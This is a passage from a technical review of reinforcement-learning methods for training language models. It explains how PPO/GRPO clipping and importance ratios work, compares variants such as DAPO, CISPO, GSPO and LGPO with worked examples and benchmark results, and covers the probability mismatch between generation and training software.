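where KL_{i,t} estimates the divergence from the reference policy at that token. PPO for language models usually puts this penalty in the rewards, while GRPO puts it directly in the objective. *DeepSeekMath* shows that, at the first update, the penalty adds β(π_ref/π_θ − 1) to the token's advantage. With β = 0.1, a token whose probability has risen from the reference policy's 0.5 to 0.65 gets an adjustment of about −0.023.

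GRPO can also use rewards for intermediate steps. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a version in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards from the steps that follow. The clipping rule is the same in both versions, so it doesn't require these rewards.

The factor 1/T_i gives every response the same total weight, so a token in a 1,000-token response counts a tenth as much as one in a 100-token response. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system from ByteDance, found that this weighting penalized long stretches of gibberish and repetition too weakly. The system instead gives every token in a group equal weight, which made training more stable but raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

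### When the gradient is zero

Taking the smaller of the two terms makes the rule one-sided. The table shows the factor that multiplies ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) when the clipping range is 0.8 to 1.2.

| Ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | ρ_t Â_t | 0 |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | ρ_t Â_t | ρ_t Â_t |
| Above 1.2 | 0 | ρ_t Â_t |

The gradient is zero only if the token's probability has already moved beyond the range in the direction its advantage favors. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the gradient remains, so training can correct it. For example, a token with an advantage of −0.3 and a ratio of 1.5 has an unclipped term of −0.45 and a clipped term of −0.36. The objective uses the smaller term, −0.45, so the update still lowers the token's probability.

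Clipping doesn't keep ratios inside the range, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that it puts no hard bound on the parameter update. PPO checks the ratios before each step, so one large step can move a token's ratio from 1 to well past 1.2. A clipped token stops contributing its own gradient, but updates from other tokens can still change its probability because all tokens share the same parameters.

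Suppose an update raises the red-and-blue policy's probability of a red first token from 0.5 to 0.65 and leaves the second token's probabilities alone. The ratio is now 0.65/0.5 = 1.3 for a red first token and 0.35/0.5 = 0.7 for a blue one. The next update on the same batch treats the first tokens as follows:

| Response | Ratio | Advantage used | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Effect on the first token |
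|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red red | 1.3 | its own, +0.3 | 0.39 | 0.36 | None |
| blue red | 0.7 | its own, −0.3 | −0.21 | −0.24 | None |
| blue red | 0.7 | the response's, +0.5 | 0.35 | 0.40 | Raises blue |

With token-level advantages, both first tokens have already moved far enough in the right direction, so clipping sets their gradients to zero. With the response-level advantage, the blue token appears to have moved in the wrong direction, because its probability has fallen even though it belongs to a successful response. Its gradient therefore remains, and the update makes a poor token more likely.

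Clipping makes this problem worse over the whole batch. "Red red" and "blue blue", which make up 80% of the responses, no longer affect the first token. The other 20% are "blue red", which raises the probability of blue, and "red blue", which lowers the probability of red. The majority would normally outweigh these lucky and unlucky exceptions, but now they push the policy back towards blue until the probability of red falls to 0.6, where both ratios are inside the range again. This limits the policy's movement, but the gradient points away from red, the better first token.

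### When every token shares one advantage

*When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) argues that token-level ratios lose their usual purpose in GRPO. In classic PPO, each ratio corrects an advantage that belongs to one action. In GRPO, all the tokens in a response share the same advantage, so only the ratio makes their updates differ. In "blue red", the ratio times the shared advantage is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for the first token and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for the second. These values differ only because the first token has become less likely since sampling. Neither is a reliable measure of the token's true advantage, which under the old policy is −0.3 for the first and +0.8 for the second.

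This describes a single response well, but the ratios still correct the average over many responses. The table shows the slope for θ, the parameter that controls the first token, when the probability of red is 0.65 and every response has an advantage of +0.5 or −0.5.

| Rule | Slope for θ |
|---|---|
| Correct value | 0.137 |
| Ratios, no clipping | 0.137 |
| No ratios, no clipping | 0.150 |
| Ratios and clipping | −0.046 |
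| Clipping, but no weighting by ratios | −0.050 |

Without clipping, the ratios give the exact slope even though the advantage is shared. Dropping the ratios causes an error of about 10%. Whether the software clips matters far more than whether it weights tokens by their ratios.

Wang and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the weighting matters little for accuracy. They trained Qwen3-4B with ordinary GRPO and again with every ratio set to 1, and final accuracy was about the same. With the ratios fixed at 1, the model's entropy fell more slowly, and its repetition and divergence from the reference model grew less. The similar accuracy isn't too surprising, since the average ratio over a response was typically about 1.0004, although they argue that small differences add up over many updates.

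Asymmetric Importance Sampling Policy Optimization (ASPO) mainly addresses how tokens in successful responses are weighted. In the standard clipped update, a token whose probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1 has a ratio of 1/9, so it gets a weak update when it seems to need a strong one. A token that has become more likely gets a stronger update until its ratio reaches the upper limit. ASPO inverts the ratio for positive advantages, so the weight in this example becomes 9, subject to a cap. On six math benchmarks, ASPO averaged 65.0% with Qwen3-4B and 71.8% with Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with 61.6% and 68.8% for GRPO.

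These gains are substantial, and inverting the ratio can help keep unlikely tokens available. But ASPO gives larger updates to low-ratio tokens in a successful response whether or not they are useful. In "blue red", it would multiply the shared advantage by 1/0.7 instead of 0.7, so the bad blue token would get an update of 0.71 instead of 0.35.

### Removing the weighting and the clipping separately

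Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, tested the ratio's two functions separately. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, a task where the model combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. They split each batch of responses into two parts and made one update on each, so clipping could act only on the second update.

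One version set the weight to 1 but still used the ratio to decide which tokens to clip. Training remained stable, and the reward was only slightly worse. The other version kept the weight but removed clipping, and training became unstable within 300 steps. Dropping the weight was also harmless in DAPO and in GSPO, which uses one ratio for the whole response.

The finding about clipping did not hold for Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Its final reward was 0.74 in the standard version, 0.71 without the weighting and 0.73 without clipping. Zhang and colleagues think clipping matters less here because the updates are smaller without that division. They ran Dr. GRPO for only 300 steps, so it might have become unstable later.

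Earlier studies also disagree about how much clipping matters. Schulman and colleagues ran the original PPO experiments on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty instead averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, largely because of a very bad result on one task. Ahmadian and colleagues, however, found that PPO clipped less than 5% of the loss in their RLHF experiments, and that removing clipping slightly improved performance.

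The likely explanation is that the policy moved slowly in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, so clipping had little to prevent. There isn't yet a much more precise theoretical explanation. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes the benefits of clipping as poorly understood and proves a bound on the number of responses needed, but only for a simplified version of PPO.

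Clipping has no effect if developers make only one update per batch, because the current and old policies are then identical when the gradient is computed, so every ratio is 1. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, GRPO improved at first under these conditions and then collapsed, drifting far from the reference model. A weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) didn't prevent this, and the reward fell to zero around step 900. They didn't test a stronger penalty in this setting, although one did stabilize a similar method without ratios or clipping.

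Training on fresh responses can collapse even though its gradient is unbiased, because the gradient gives the right direction only on average and a step can still be too large. The result doesn't show that all training with one update per batch will collapse. The run also used larger minibatches than the one with two updates, so clipping wasn't the only difference between them. Still, GRPO also became unstable with two updates per batch when only clipping was removed, which supports Zhang and colleagues' explanation.

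### LGPO: a limit without the old probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, Likelihood-Gated Policy Optimization (LGPO), ignores responses that the current model already finds very likely. For a response of T tokens, LGPO calculates

ℓ = (1/T) Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

and maximizes

E under π_old of c × Σ_t Â_t log π_θ(a_t | s_t),

where c is 1 if ℓ ≤ −0.15 and 0 otherwise. The threshold corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.86 (the geometric mean). Neither formula contains the old policy's probabilities, so developers don't need to record or recompute them.

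The justification is a theorem about small changes in probability. If a token's probability p changes by δ, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is at least about

δ² / (2p(1 − p)).

A change of 0.005 therefore counts about 25 times as much at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5. The theorem doesn't show that training makes equally large changes at both probabilities. The gradient for a nearly certain token is small, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Adam optimizer, which rescales gradients, can still change the token's probability substantially.

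The LGPO ablations support the rule more directly. Training collapsed within 100 steps when LGPO ignored the same share of responses at random. It also collapsed when LGPO ignored only the likely responses with positive advantages and kept the likely ones with negative advantages. Negative updates may be especially harmful because a wrong answer can contain many correct steps, and a shared negative advantage penalizes all of them.

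LGPO remained stable with one update per batch and performed about as well as GRPO in the standard setting. With the 3-billion-parameter model, LGPO averaged 26.0% on four math benchmarks and GRPO averaged 25.5%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the averages were 34.0% and 33.0%. These differences are too small to show that LGPO is more accurate. LGPO had a larger lead on Countdown with 16 updates per batch, where its final reward was 0.76 and GRPO's was 0.66.

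LGPO took 2.85 hours per epoch on two H100 GPUs instead of 3.37, which is about 15% less time. Zhang and colleagues report the saving as about 18%, which is the increase in speed. The saving comes from skipping a pass through the model that recomputes the old probabilities. A GRPO system that already reuses the probabilities recorded during generation would save less time by switching to LGPO.

Raising the threshold towards zero caused early collapse, while lowering it discarded too much of the training signal. The experiments cover only models with up to 3 billion parameters, on tasks with checkable answers. Zhang and colleagues expect LGPO to perform worse when the responses come from a much older policy, because it no longer corrects for the difference between that policy and the current one.

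### Which tokens get clipped

A ratio measures relative change, so it says little about how much probability has moved. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this makes it a poor limit for models with large vocabularies. They prefer to measure total variation, the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others:

TV = ½ E under π_old of |ρ − 1|.

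The average covers every possible next token, while PPO checks |ρ − 1| only for the token in the recorded response. In the red-and-blue example, the total variation at the first token is 0.15, because that much probability moved from blue to red.

Qi and colleagues' method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), keeps PPO's one-sided rule but limits this divergence instead of the ratio. Its simplest version limits the change in the recorded token's probability, |π_θ(a) − π_old(a)|, which never exceeds the total variation. The table compares PPO's usual range with a limit of 0.1 on that change. The first and last rows use Qi and colleagues' examples.

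| Change in probability | Ratio | Within PPO's range? | Probability moved | Within a limit of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 → 0.01 | 100 | No | 0.0099 | Yes |
| 0.5 → 0.65 | 1.3 | No | 0.15 | No |
| 0.99 → 0.80 | 0.81 | Yes | 0.19 | No |

When Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO, the clipped tokens mostly had probabilities below 0.15. They also tended to occur where the model was uncertain about the next token, which is often where a response can take a different direction. Removing the clipping limits for tokens with probabilities below 0.1 made learning much faster.

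In another experiment, Qi and colleagues looked for the updates that cause collapse. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 math problems it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable method should eventually reach 100% accuracy. Training collapsed with an ordinary policy gradient that used ratios but no clipping. It became stable when they blocked only the updates to negative-advantage tokens whose probabilities had already fallen by at least 0.5. The blocked updates were at most about 0.5% of the total.

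This is strong evidence that a few negative updates can ruin a training run, and it fits Zhang and colleagues' finding about likely responses. PPO with a lower limit of 0.8 would also have blocked these updates, because a probability that has fallen by 0.5 or more has a ratio of at most 0.5. The result is therefore not evidence against PPO's range in particular. The stronger arguments for DPPO are the freedom it gives rare tokens and its results in direct comparisons. In five larger experiments, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and reached higher scores, while the other methods were often unstable.

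A smaller comparison found less benefit. *Ratio-Free Policy Optimization* (2026) compared limiting the ratio to within 0.2 of 1 with limiting the change in probability to 0.1, keeping everything else the same. The limit on the change is looser for any token with an old probability below 0.5, and at 0.001 it allows a change 500 times as large. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 86.9% (±1.1 points) with the limit on the change and 85.8% with the limit on the ratio. How much the ratio's tighter restriction on rare tokens lowers accuracy seems to depend on the rest of the training setup.

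### DAPO: a higher upper limit

*DAPO* proposes a simpler change, Clip-Higher, which keeps the lower limit at 0.8 but raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28. This is meant to prevent entropy collapse, in which the model puts so much probability on a few tokens at each step that its responses to a prompt are nearly identical and it stops finding better ones.

With an upper limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio, the incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 ends at 0.012. A token at 0.9 has no effective upper limit, since 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. Clip-Higher uses a limit of 1.28, which lets the rare token rise only to 0.0128, but the difference can compound over batches. If the limits held exactly, going from 0.01 to 0.5 would take at least 22 batches at 1.2 and 16 at 1.28.

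In the DAPO experiments, Clip-Higher kept entropy higher and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 36% to 38%. The researchers added their changes one after another to a 32-billion-parameter model, so the size of each gain may depend on the order. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), by a separate team, reports that a higher upper limit helped preserve entropy in longer training runs.

DAPO does not relax the lower limit because doing so could push the probabilities of some tokens to zero. Qi and colleagues' results partly support this choice. When they removed only the lower limit for rare tokens, the model learned faster at first, but its entropy later collapsed. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but barely sped up learning, and removing both worked best. This pattern matches the title finding of *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

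### CISPO: capping the weight but keeping the gradient

The company MiniMax had a related problem while training a reasoning model. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" often mark where a model reconsiders its reasoning, but the base model rarely used them. Their ratios rose quickly, so GRPO clipped them after the first update. MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates per batch, so these tokens contributed nothing to most of them. Raising the upper limit, as DAPO does, helped less in this setting.

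MiniMax's solution, Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization (CISPO), caps the ratio without removing the token's gradient. The gradient for a token is

min(ρ_t, 1 + ε) Â_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t).

The software treats the capped ratio as a fixed number and differentiates only the log-probability. MiniMax set no effective lower limit on the ratio. In "red red", PPO drops the first token once its ratio reaches 1.3, while CISPO with a cap of 1.2 still gives it a weight of 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. With response-level advantages, the slope for θ over the whole batch is 0.131, close to the correct value of 0.137.

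CISPO's drawback is that it never cuts off a token's updates. Lambert explains that the cap only limits how much the ratio can amplify a token's signal. If the advantage is positive, every further update on the batch pushes the token's probability higher.

Results with CISPO differ widely. In MiniMax's own test with a 32-billion-parameter model, CISPO matched DAPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 in half as many steps. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes how later models continued to use it, and *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a comparison in which it performed best of recent methods in the long run. But CISPO collapsed in several of Qi and colleagues' experiments. In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), Lei, Cheng and Tao also saw it collapse with Qwen3-8B-Base, even when they used each batch of responses without delay.

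CISPO probably works well when something else keeps the policy from moving too far, such as small updates or close agreement between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them. *MiniMax-M1* gives a formula that combines CISPO's capped weight with PPO's rule for ignoring tokens, so developers can restore a limit if training becomes unstable.

### Monitoring the updates

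The clipped fraction is the share of tokens for which clipping sets the gradient to zero. It can be smaller than the share of tokens whose ratios are outside the range. In the red-and-blue example with response-level advantages, all the first tokens have ratios outside the range, but only 80% have zero gradients.

Typical values vary widely. Ahmadian and colleagues' 5% is at the low end. In *Enrichment-Oriented Virtual Screening of Perovskite Solar Cells through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which used PPO to search for solar-cell materials, the fraction was between 40% and 64%. A high fraction means that much of the data has no effect on later updates on a batch, so it may help to make fewer updates or lower the learning rate. At the first update the fraction should be zero. If it isn't, the recorded old probabilities probably differ from those the training software computes, a problem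 that *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) describes.

The KL divergence from π_old measures how far the policy has moved since it generated the batch. Developers can estimate it by averaging

ρ_t − 1 − log ρ_t

over the recorded tokens. When red's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.65, this is 0.038 for a red first token and 0.057 for a blue one, for an average of 0.047. With one update per batch, the estimate is always zero before the update, so developers have to run the model on the same responses again afterwards.

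An average can also hide the rare updates that do the most damage. Qi and colleagues' results suggest separately tracking the share of tokens with negative advantages whose probabilities have fallen by more than 0.5. Tracking the KL divergence from the reference policy is useful too, because many small updates can add up to a large change even when each batch looks normal.

Entropy usually falls as a model learns, but a rapid fall while accuracy has stopped improving suggests that the model is no longer exploring. Very high entropy is also a bad sign. In Lei and colleagues' experiments, entropy rose sharply when CISPO collapsed. In Zhang and colleagues' test with 16 updates per batch, GRPO ended with a lower reward than LGPO and a higher entropy (2.21 versus 0.80).

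## Choosing and measuring the probability ratio

To compute the probability ratio used in clipping, developers have to choose how much of the response it covers and where to get the old probabilities.

### Why the exact correction is unusable

The exact importance ratio for a response is the product of its tokens' ratios. For a 1,000-token response, a ratio of 1.01 on every token gives a product of about 21,000, and a ratio of 0.99 gives about 0.00004. The first response would dominate the batch and the second would contribute almost nothing, although the two policies' probabilities for each token in these responses differ by only 1%.

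In practice some ratios are above 1 and some below, but they don't cancel well enough. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, give the variance of the product when the token ratios are independent:

(1 + χ²₁) × (1 + χ²₂) × … × (1 + χ²_T) − 1,

where χ²_t is the variance of the ratio at token t. Suppose the old policy chose between two tokens with equal probability at every position, and the current policy chooses them 55% and 45% of the time. Each χ² is then 0.01. The variance of the product is 1.7 after 100 tokens and about 21,000 after 1,000. The average ratio is still exactly 1, but a typical 1,000-token response has a ratio of around 0.007, and a few very rare responses with enormous ratios make up the difference. Most batches wouldn't contain any of them.

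### What shorter ratios leave uncorrected

PPO and GRPO avoid this problem by using only the current token's ratio. The prefix ratio is a compromise that multiplies the ratios of all tokens from the start of the response through the current one.

Suppose updates have raised the red-and-blue policy's probability of a red first token from 0.5 to 0.65, and its probability of red after blue from 0.2 to 0.3. For the response "blue red", the single-token ratios are 0.7 and 1.5. The prefix ratios are 0.7 and 1.05, and the response ratio is 1.05 for both tokens. The table shows the resulting slopes for θ, which controls the first token, and φ, which controls the second token after red, when every token's weight is the response's score.

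| Ratio | Slope for θ | Slope for φ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 0.114 | 0.104 |
| Single token | 0.137 | 0.080 |
| Prefix | 0.137 | 0.104 |
| Whole response | 0.114 | 0.104 |

The single-token ratio makes the slope for φ too small because only 50% of the recorded responses begin with red, while the current policy begins with red 65% of the time. The prefix ratio corrects this but still gets the slope for θ wrong, because the scores depend on second tokens that the old policy chose. After blue, 20% of the recorded responses succeed, while the current policy would succeed 30% of the time. Only the response ratio corrects for the tokens both before and after a given token.

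Zhang, Ye and colleagues prove that the prefix ratio is unbiased and less noisy than the response ratio. The proof assumes that each token has its own true advantage, which would already account for the current policy's continuations. In their experiments, they instead copy one response-level advantage to every token, as GRPO does, so the proof doesn't apply to those experiments.

The single-token ratio is nevertheless a good approximation near π_old. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, write each token's ratio as 1 + δ_t and expand the product:

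(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂) … (1 + δ_T) ≈ 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T.

The approximation drops only products of two or more δs. The gradient of the right-hand side is the sum of the single-token gradients, so the token-level objective and the exact objective have the same gradient at π_old. In the red-and-blue example, the error in the slope for φ is 23%. The error would be 3% if the policy had moved a tenth as far.

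The accuracy of the approximation depends on the total change over the response. If the ratio is 1.0001 on each of 1,000 tokens, the product is about 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1. If the ratio is 1.01 on each token, the product is about 21,000 and the approximation gives 11.

### GSPO: one averaged ratio per response

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, use the whole response but shrink the ratio by taking its T-th root:

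s = ( π_θ(y | x) / π_old(y | x) )^(1/T).

The ratio s is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so if all 1,000 tokens have a ratio of 1.01, s is also 1.01. GSPO weights every token in the response by s and clips the response as a whole.

They argue that the unit of optimization should match the unit of reward. They also argue that a token ratio can't correct anything when there is only one sample from each next-token distribution, but this is too strong. One sample gives a noisy correction for the choice of a token, but the correction is right on average, and training averages over many tokens and responses. Their complaint about noise is more convincing, since token weights vary for reasons unrelated to which tokens helped. A later derivation by Zheng, Lin and colleagues, from the same team at Alibaba, also supports token-level ratios as long as the policies are close.

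GSPO's clipping range in the original experiments was 0.9997 to 1.0004. This lets the total probability of a 1,000-token response fall by 26% or rise by 49%, and that of a 10,000-token response fall by 95% or become 55 times as large. *ReSPO* (2026) criticizes this dependence on length. A short response and a long one can get the same GSPO weight, s, even if the long one's probability has changed by a much larger factor. The weight is therefore a biased correction for old data, and the bias grows with length.

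In the original tests, which used a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B and four updates per batch, GSPO still scored higher than GRPO on math and programming with the same compute, although it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. After one update, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same response changed, so individual token probabilities could jump. Unlike GSPO, GRPO needed an extra technique to cope with this.

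### Two ways of using the prefix

Zhang, Ye and colleagues' method, CTPO, uses the prefix ratio and widens the clipping range along the response. The logarithm of the prefix ratio is a sum of t terms, so its standard deviation grows roughly as √t, which they also observed during training. CTPO therefore limits the ratio at position t to between

exp(−0.025√t) and exp(0.05√t).

The widening range allows probability ratios from 0.98 to 1.05 for the first token and from 0.78 to 1.65 for the hundredth. With a fixed range, up to 20% of late tokens fell outside the limits, but almost no early ones did. With the widening range, about 5–10% of tokens fell outside throughout.

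They trained models to solve competition math problems with the help of a Python interpreter. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.2 | 54.6 |
| GSPO | 47.7 | 55.5 |
| Prefix ratio, fixed range | – | 55.7 |
| CTPO | 51.4 | 58.8 |

With the larger model, the prefix ratio alone was no better than GSPO, so the gain came almost entirely from the widening range. About three quarters of that gain came from AIME 2025, a benchmark with only 30 problems. GRPO also beat CTPO on one of the four benchmarks, 51.5% to 48.0%.

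Lei and colleagues consider the full prefix product too unstable, so their method, MinPRO, multiplies the current token's ratio by only the smallest ratio before it. If the earlier ratios are 1.1, 0.5 and 1.2 and the current one is 1, the full product is 0.66 and MinPRO uses 0.5. The idea is that one very low ratio is enough to suggest the current policy would not have written this text, so later tokens should count for less.

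They tested this by delaying training. They split each batch into 16 updates, so a delay of 2 means the responses were 32 to 47 updates old. The table shows average accuracy for Qwen3-8B-Base on seven math benchmarks. M2PO is an earlier clipping method for old responses.

| Method | No delay | Delay of 2 | Delay of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.8 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| GSPO | 59.2 | 50.0 | 48.2 |
| CISPO | 58.7 | 56.8 | 56.6 |
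| M2PO | 58.5 | 58.7 | 56.9 |
| MinPRO | 59.3 | 59.4 | 58.3 |
| Full prefix product | – | – | 52.7 |

The choice of ratio made little difference when responses were fresh but a large difference when they were old. MinPRO still scored 57.2 at a delay of 16. It caps weights in the same way as CISPO, so CISPO is the fairest comparison, and MinPRO beat it by 0.6 to 2.6 points. Lei and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks, so the scores leave out some of the damage when a run collapses later.

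The full prefix product did worse than CISPO in this test, which seems to contradict CTPO's results. But the responses here were 64 to 79 updates old and the cap was fixed, so late tokens could easily hit it. Length also affects MinPRO. The smallest ratio so far can never rise as the response goes on, so later tokens tend to get lower weights, which may be part of why MinPRO is stable.

### Where the old probabilities come from

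Calculating a probability ratio requires a propensity for each token. The software that generates the response can save each token's probability as it samples, or the training software can recompute the probabilities by running the old model on the finished text. If neither is possible, a developer can fit a model to the recorded text and use that model's probabilities as estimates, as Q-SFT does.

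Saved probabilities are the only direct record of how the text was sampled, and they have to reflect the sampling settings. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 changes the propensities to 0.94 and 0.06. Recomputing propensities requires the version of the model that generated the text, which is a problem for systems that generate and train at the same time. Zheng, Lin and colleagues point out that several versions of the model may write different parts of one response, in which case no single version can reproduce all its propensities.

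Estimated propensities are riskier, and how much riskier depends on whether the ratio covers a single token or the whole response. If the estimate is 1% too low at every token, each single-token ratio is about 1% too high, but the ratio for a 1,000-token response is too high by a factor of about 23,000.

Human-written text has no propensities, because its tokens weren't drawn from a known distribution. A developer can fit a model to the text, but the resulting probabilities describe the model's imitation of the writer. The developer can also set every ratio to 1, which amounts to weighted supervised fine-tuning and makes no off-policy correction. Logs from a commercial model may be just as difficult to use if the provider didn't return token probabilities, because the customer can't run the model again to compute them.

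### The same weights, different probabilities

A token's probability saved during generation usually differs from the one recomputed for training, even when the model's weights are the same. Most systems generate text with software built for speed, such as vLLM or SGLang, and train with different software, such as FSDP or Megatron. The two add the same numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the result depend on the order. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, there is no number between 256 and 258, so adding 1 to 256 twice leaves 256, while adding 1 and 1 first gives 258. These differences can accumulate in a large network, and in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model a small one can send a token to a different expert.

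There are then two ratios to keep apart. Let q be the probability that the generation software gave the token, and p the probability that the training software gives it with the same weights. The full ratio splits into

π_θ / q = (p / q) × (π_θ / p).

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, call p/q the mismatch ratio and π_θ/p the update ratio. If q = 0.40, p = 0.50 and training has since raised the probability to 0.55, the mismatch ratio is 1.25, the update ratio is 1.1 and the full ratio is 1.375.

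If a system saves its propensities and uses the full ratio in PPO, this token exceeds the 1.2 limit, even though training has raised its probability by only 10%. Recomputing the propensities gives a ratio of 1.1 but leaves the mismatch uncorrected. The usual solution is to clip using the update ratio and multiply the result by the mismatch ratio. This corrects only for the choice of the current token, not for the text before it, which also came from the generation software.

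*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the probabilities that the generation software and the training software give the same token. The average difference was small, but the largest in a batch was often close to 1.0. The paper's text describes this as a difference in probabilities, but its formula and chart use log-probabilities, so a difference of 1.0 means that one program gives the token about 2.7 times the probability that the other does. In one response from Qwen3-8B, the generation software picked the word "that", while the training software gave the highest probability to a colon and a new line.

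To find out whether this matters, the researchers built VeXact, generation software whose probabilities exactly match those of the training software. They first trained with one update per batch and no clipping, so old responses couldn't cause any instability. With vLLM, the reward of Qwen3-30B-A3B rose to 0.574 by step 280 and then fell to 0.255. With VeXact, it kept rising and reached 0.753. A smaller model without mixture-of-experts layers also became unstable with vLLM.

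They then trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, using four updates per batch. With VeXact, the reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputed propensities, it fell from 0.87 to 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered and later collapsed to almost zero. With saved propensities, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. Other random seeds gave the same pattern.

According to the paper, saved propensities failed, despite being the correct ones, because training improves the policy as the training software computes it, and some of those improvements don't carry over to the generation software. In a check on the first ten steps, 17.3% of tokens changed probability in the opposite direction to their advantage, compared with none under VeXact. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) likewise argues that training should improve the policy in the generation software, since that is the one people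 use.

### Truncating, masking and dropping

Weighting each token by its exact mismatch ratio would correct the choice of token, but a few huge ratios would add a lot of noise. Yu and colleagues trace this noise to a formula. If ε is the difference between the log-odds that the two programs give a token, then

p/q = p + (1 − p)e^ε.

When the two programs differ by ε = 2, the mismatch ratio is 6.8 for a token with p = 0.1 but only 1.06 for one with p = 0.99. They found that ε varied little with the token's probability, so unlikely tokens have the most extreme ratios even when the programs disagree no more than usual. In one trained MoE model, ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance.

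The simplest remedy is truncated importance sampling, which caps the mismatch ratio at a constant such as 2. Masking instead ignores any token whose ratio is outside a set range. Yu and colleagues propose calibrated importance sampling (CIS), which sets the cap at 1 + 2.3(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. The cap is 3.07 at p = 0.1 and 1.02 at p = 0.99. The table shows average accuracy on five math benchmarks for three MoE models, with three runs each.

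| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| None | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact token ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Truncated at the token | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Masked tokens (IcePop) | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Truncated at the response | 32.3 | 36.0 | 69.0 |
| GSPO | 28.9 | 36.5 | 69.2 |
| FP16 precision | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
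| CIS | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

CIS did best on all three models, but most of the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. The results also undermine the claim that GSPO is naturally tolerant of mismatch, because GSPO did well on two models but left the third no better than before training.

A low constant cap can greatly reduce accuracy. Lowering the cap from 2 to 1.13 made it affect about as many tokens as CIS does, and average accuracy on the first model fell to 8.9%. Most of the weight that a low constant cap removes comes from unlikely tokens, which may be the ones the model most needs to learn from.

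In the VeXact experiments, the best remedy combined token-level truncation with dropping any response whose total mismatch was too large. Training with this remedy closely followed the run without mismatch. Dropping responses worked better when the rule used the mismatch ratio than when it used the full ratio, which also reflects how far training has moved the policy.

*Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy* (2026) instead subtracts |p − q| from each token's advantage. In the example with 0.50 and 0.40, the token's advantage would fall by 0.1. This can't produce extreme values, but it penalizes tokens to which the programs assign different probabilities, so it changes the goal of training instead of correcting the average.

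### Making the two programs agree

A more direct solution is to reduce the mismatch itself. VeXact eliminates it by using the same model code in both programs and fixing the order of every sum. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *QaRL*, estimate that exact matching roughly halves the speed. FP16, another 16-bit format, rounds more finely than BF16 and needs no new code, but it helped only slightly in Yu and colleagues' tests. Gu and colleagues also had numerical failures when they stored the model's weights in FP16.

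Mismatch gets worse when developers save time by generating text with a quantized model, which stores its numbers in 8 or 4 bits. Generation takes roughly 70% of training time, so they have a strong incentive to speed it up. Gu and colleagues address the mismatch with quantization-aware training, in which the training software also uses the low-precision numbers to compute probabilities, but computes gradients and stores the weights at higher precision. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base trained this way averaged 51.2% on math problems, compared with 45.7% when only generation was quantized and 52.1% with BF16 throughout. The method was also 1.3 times as fast as BF16.

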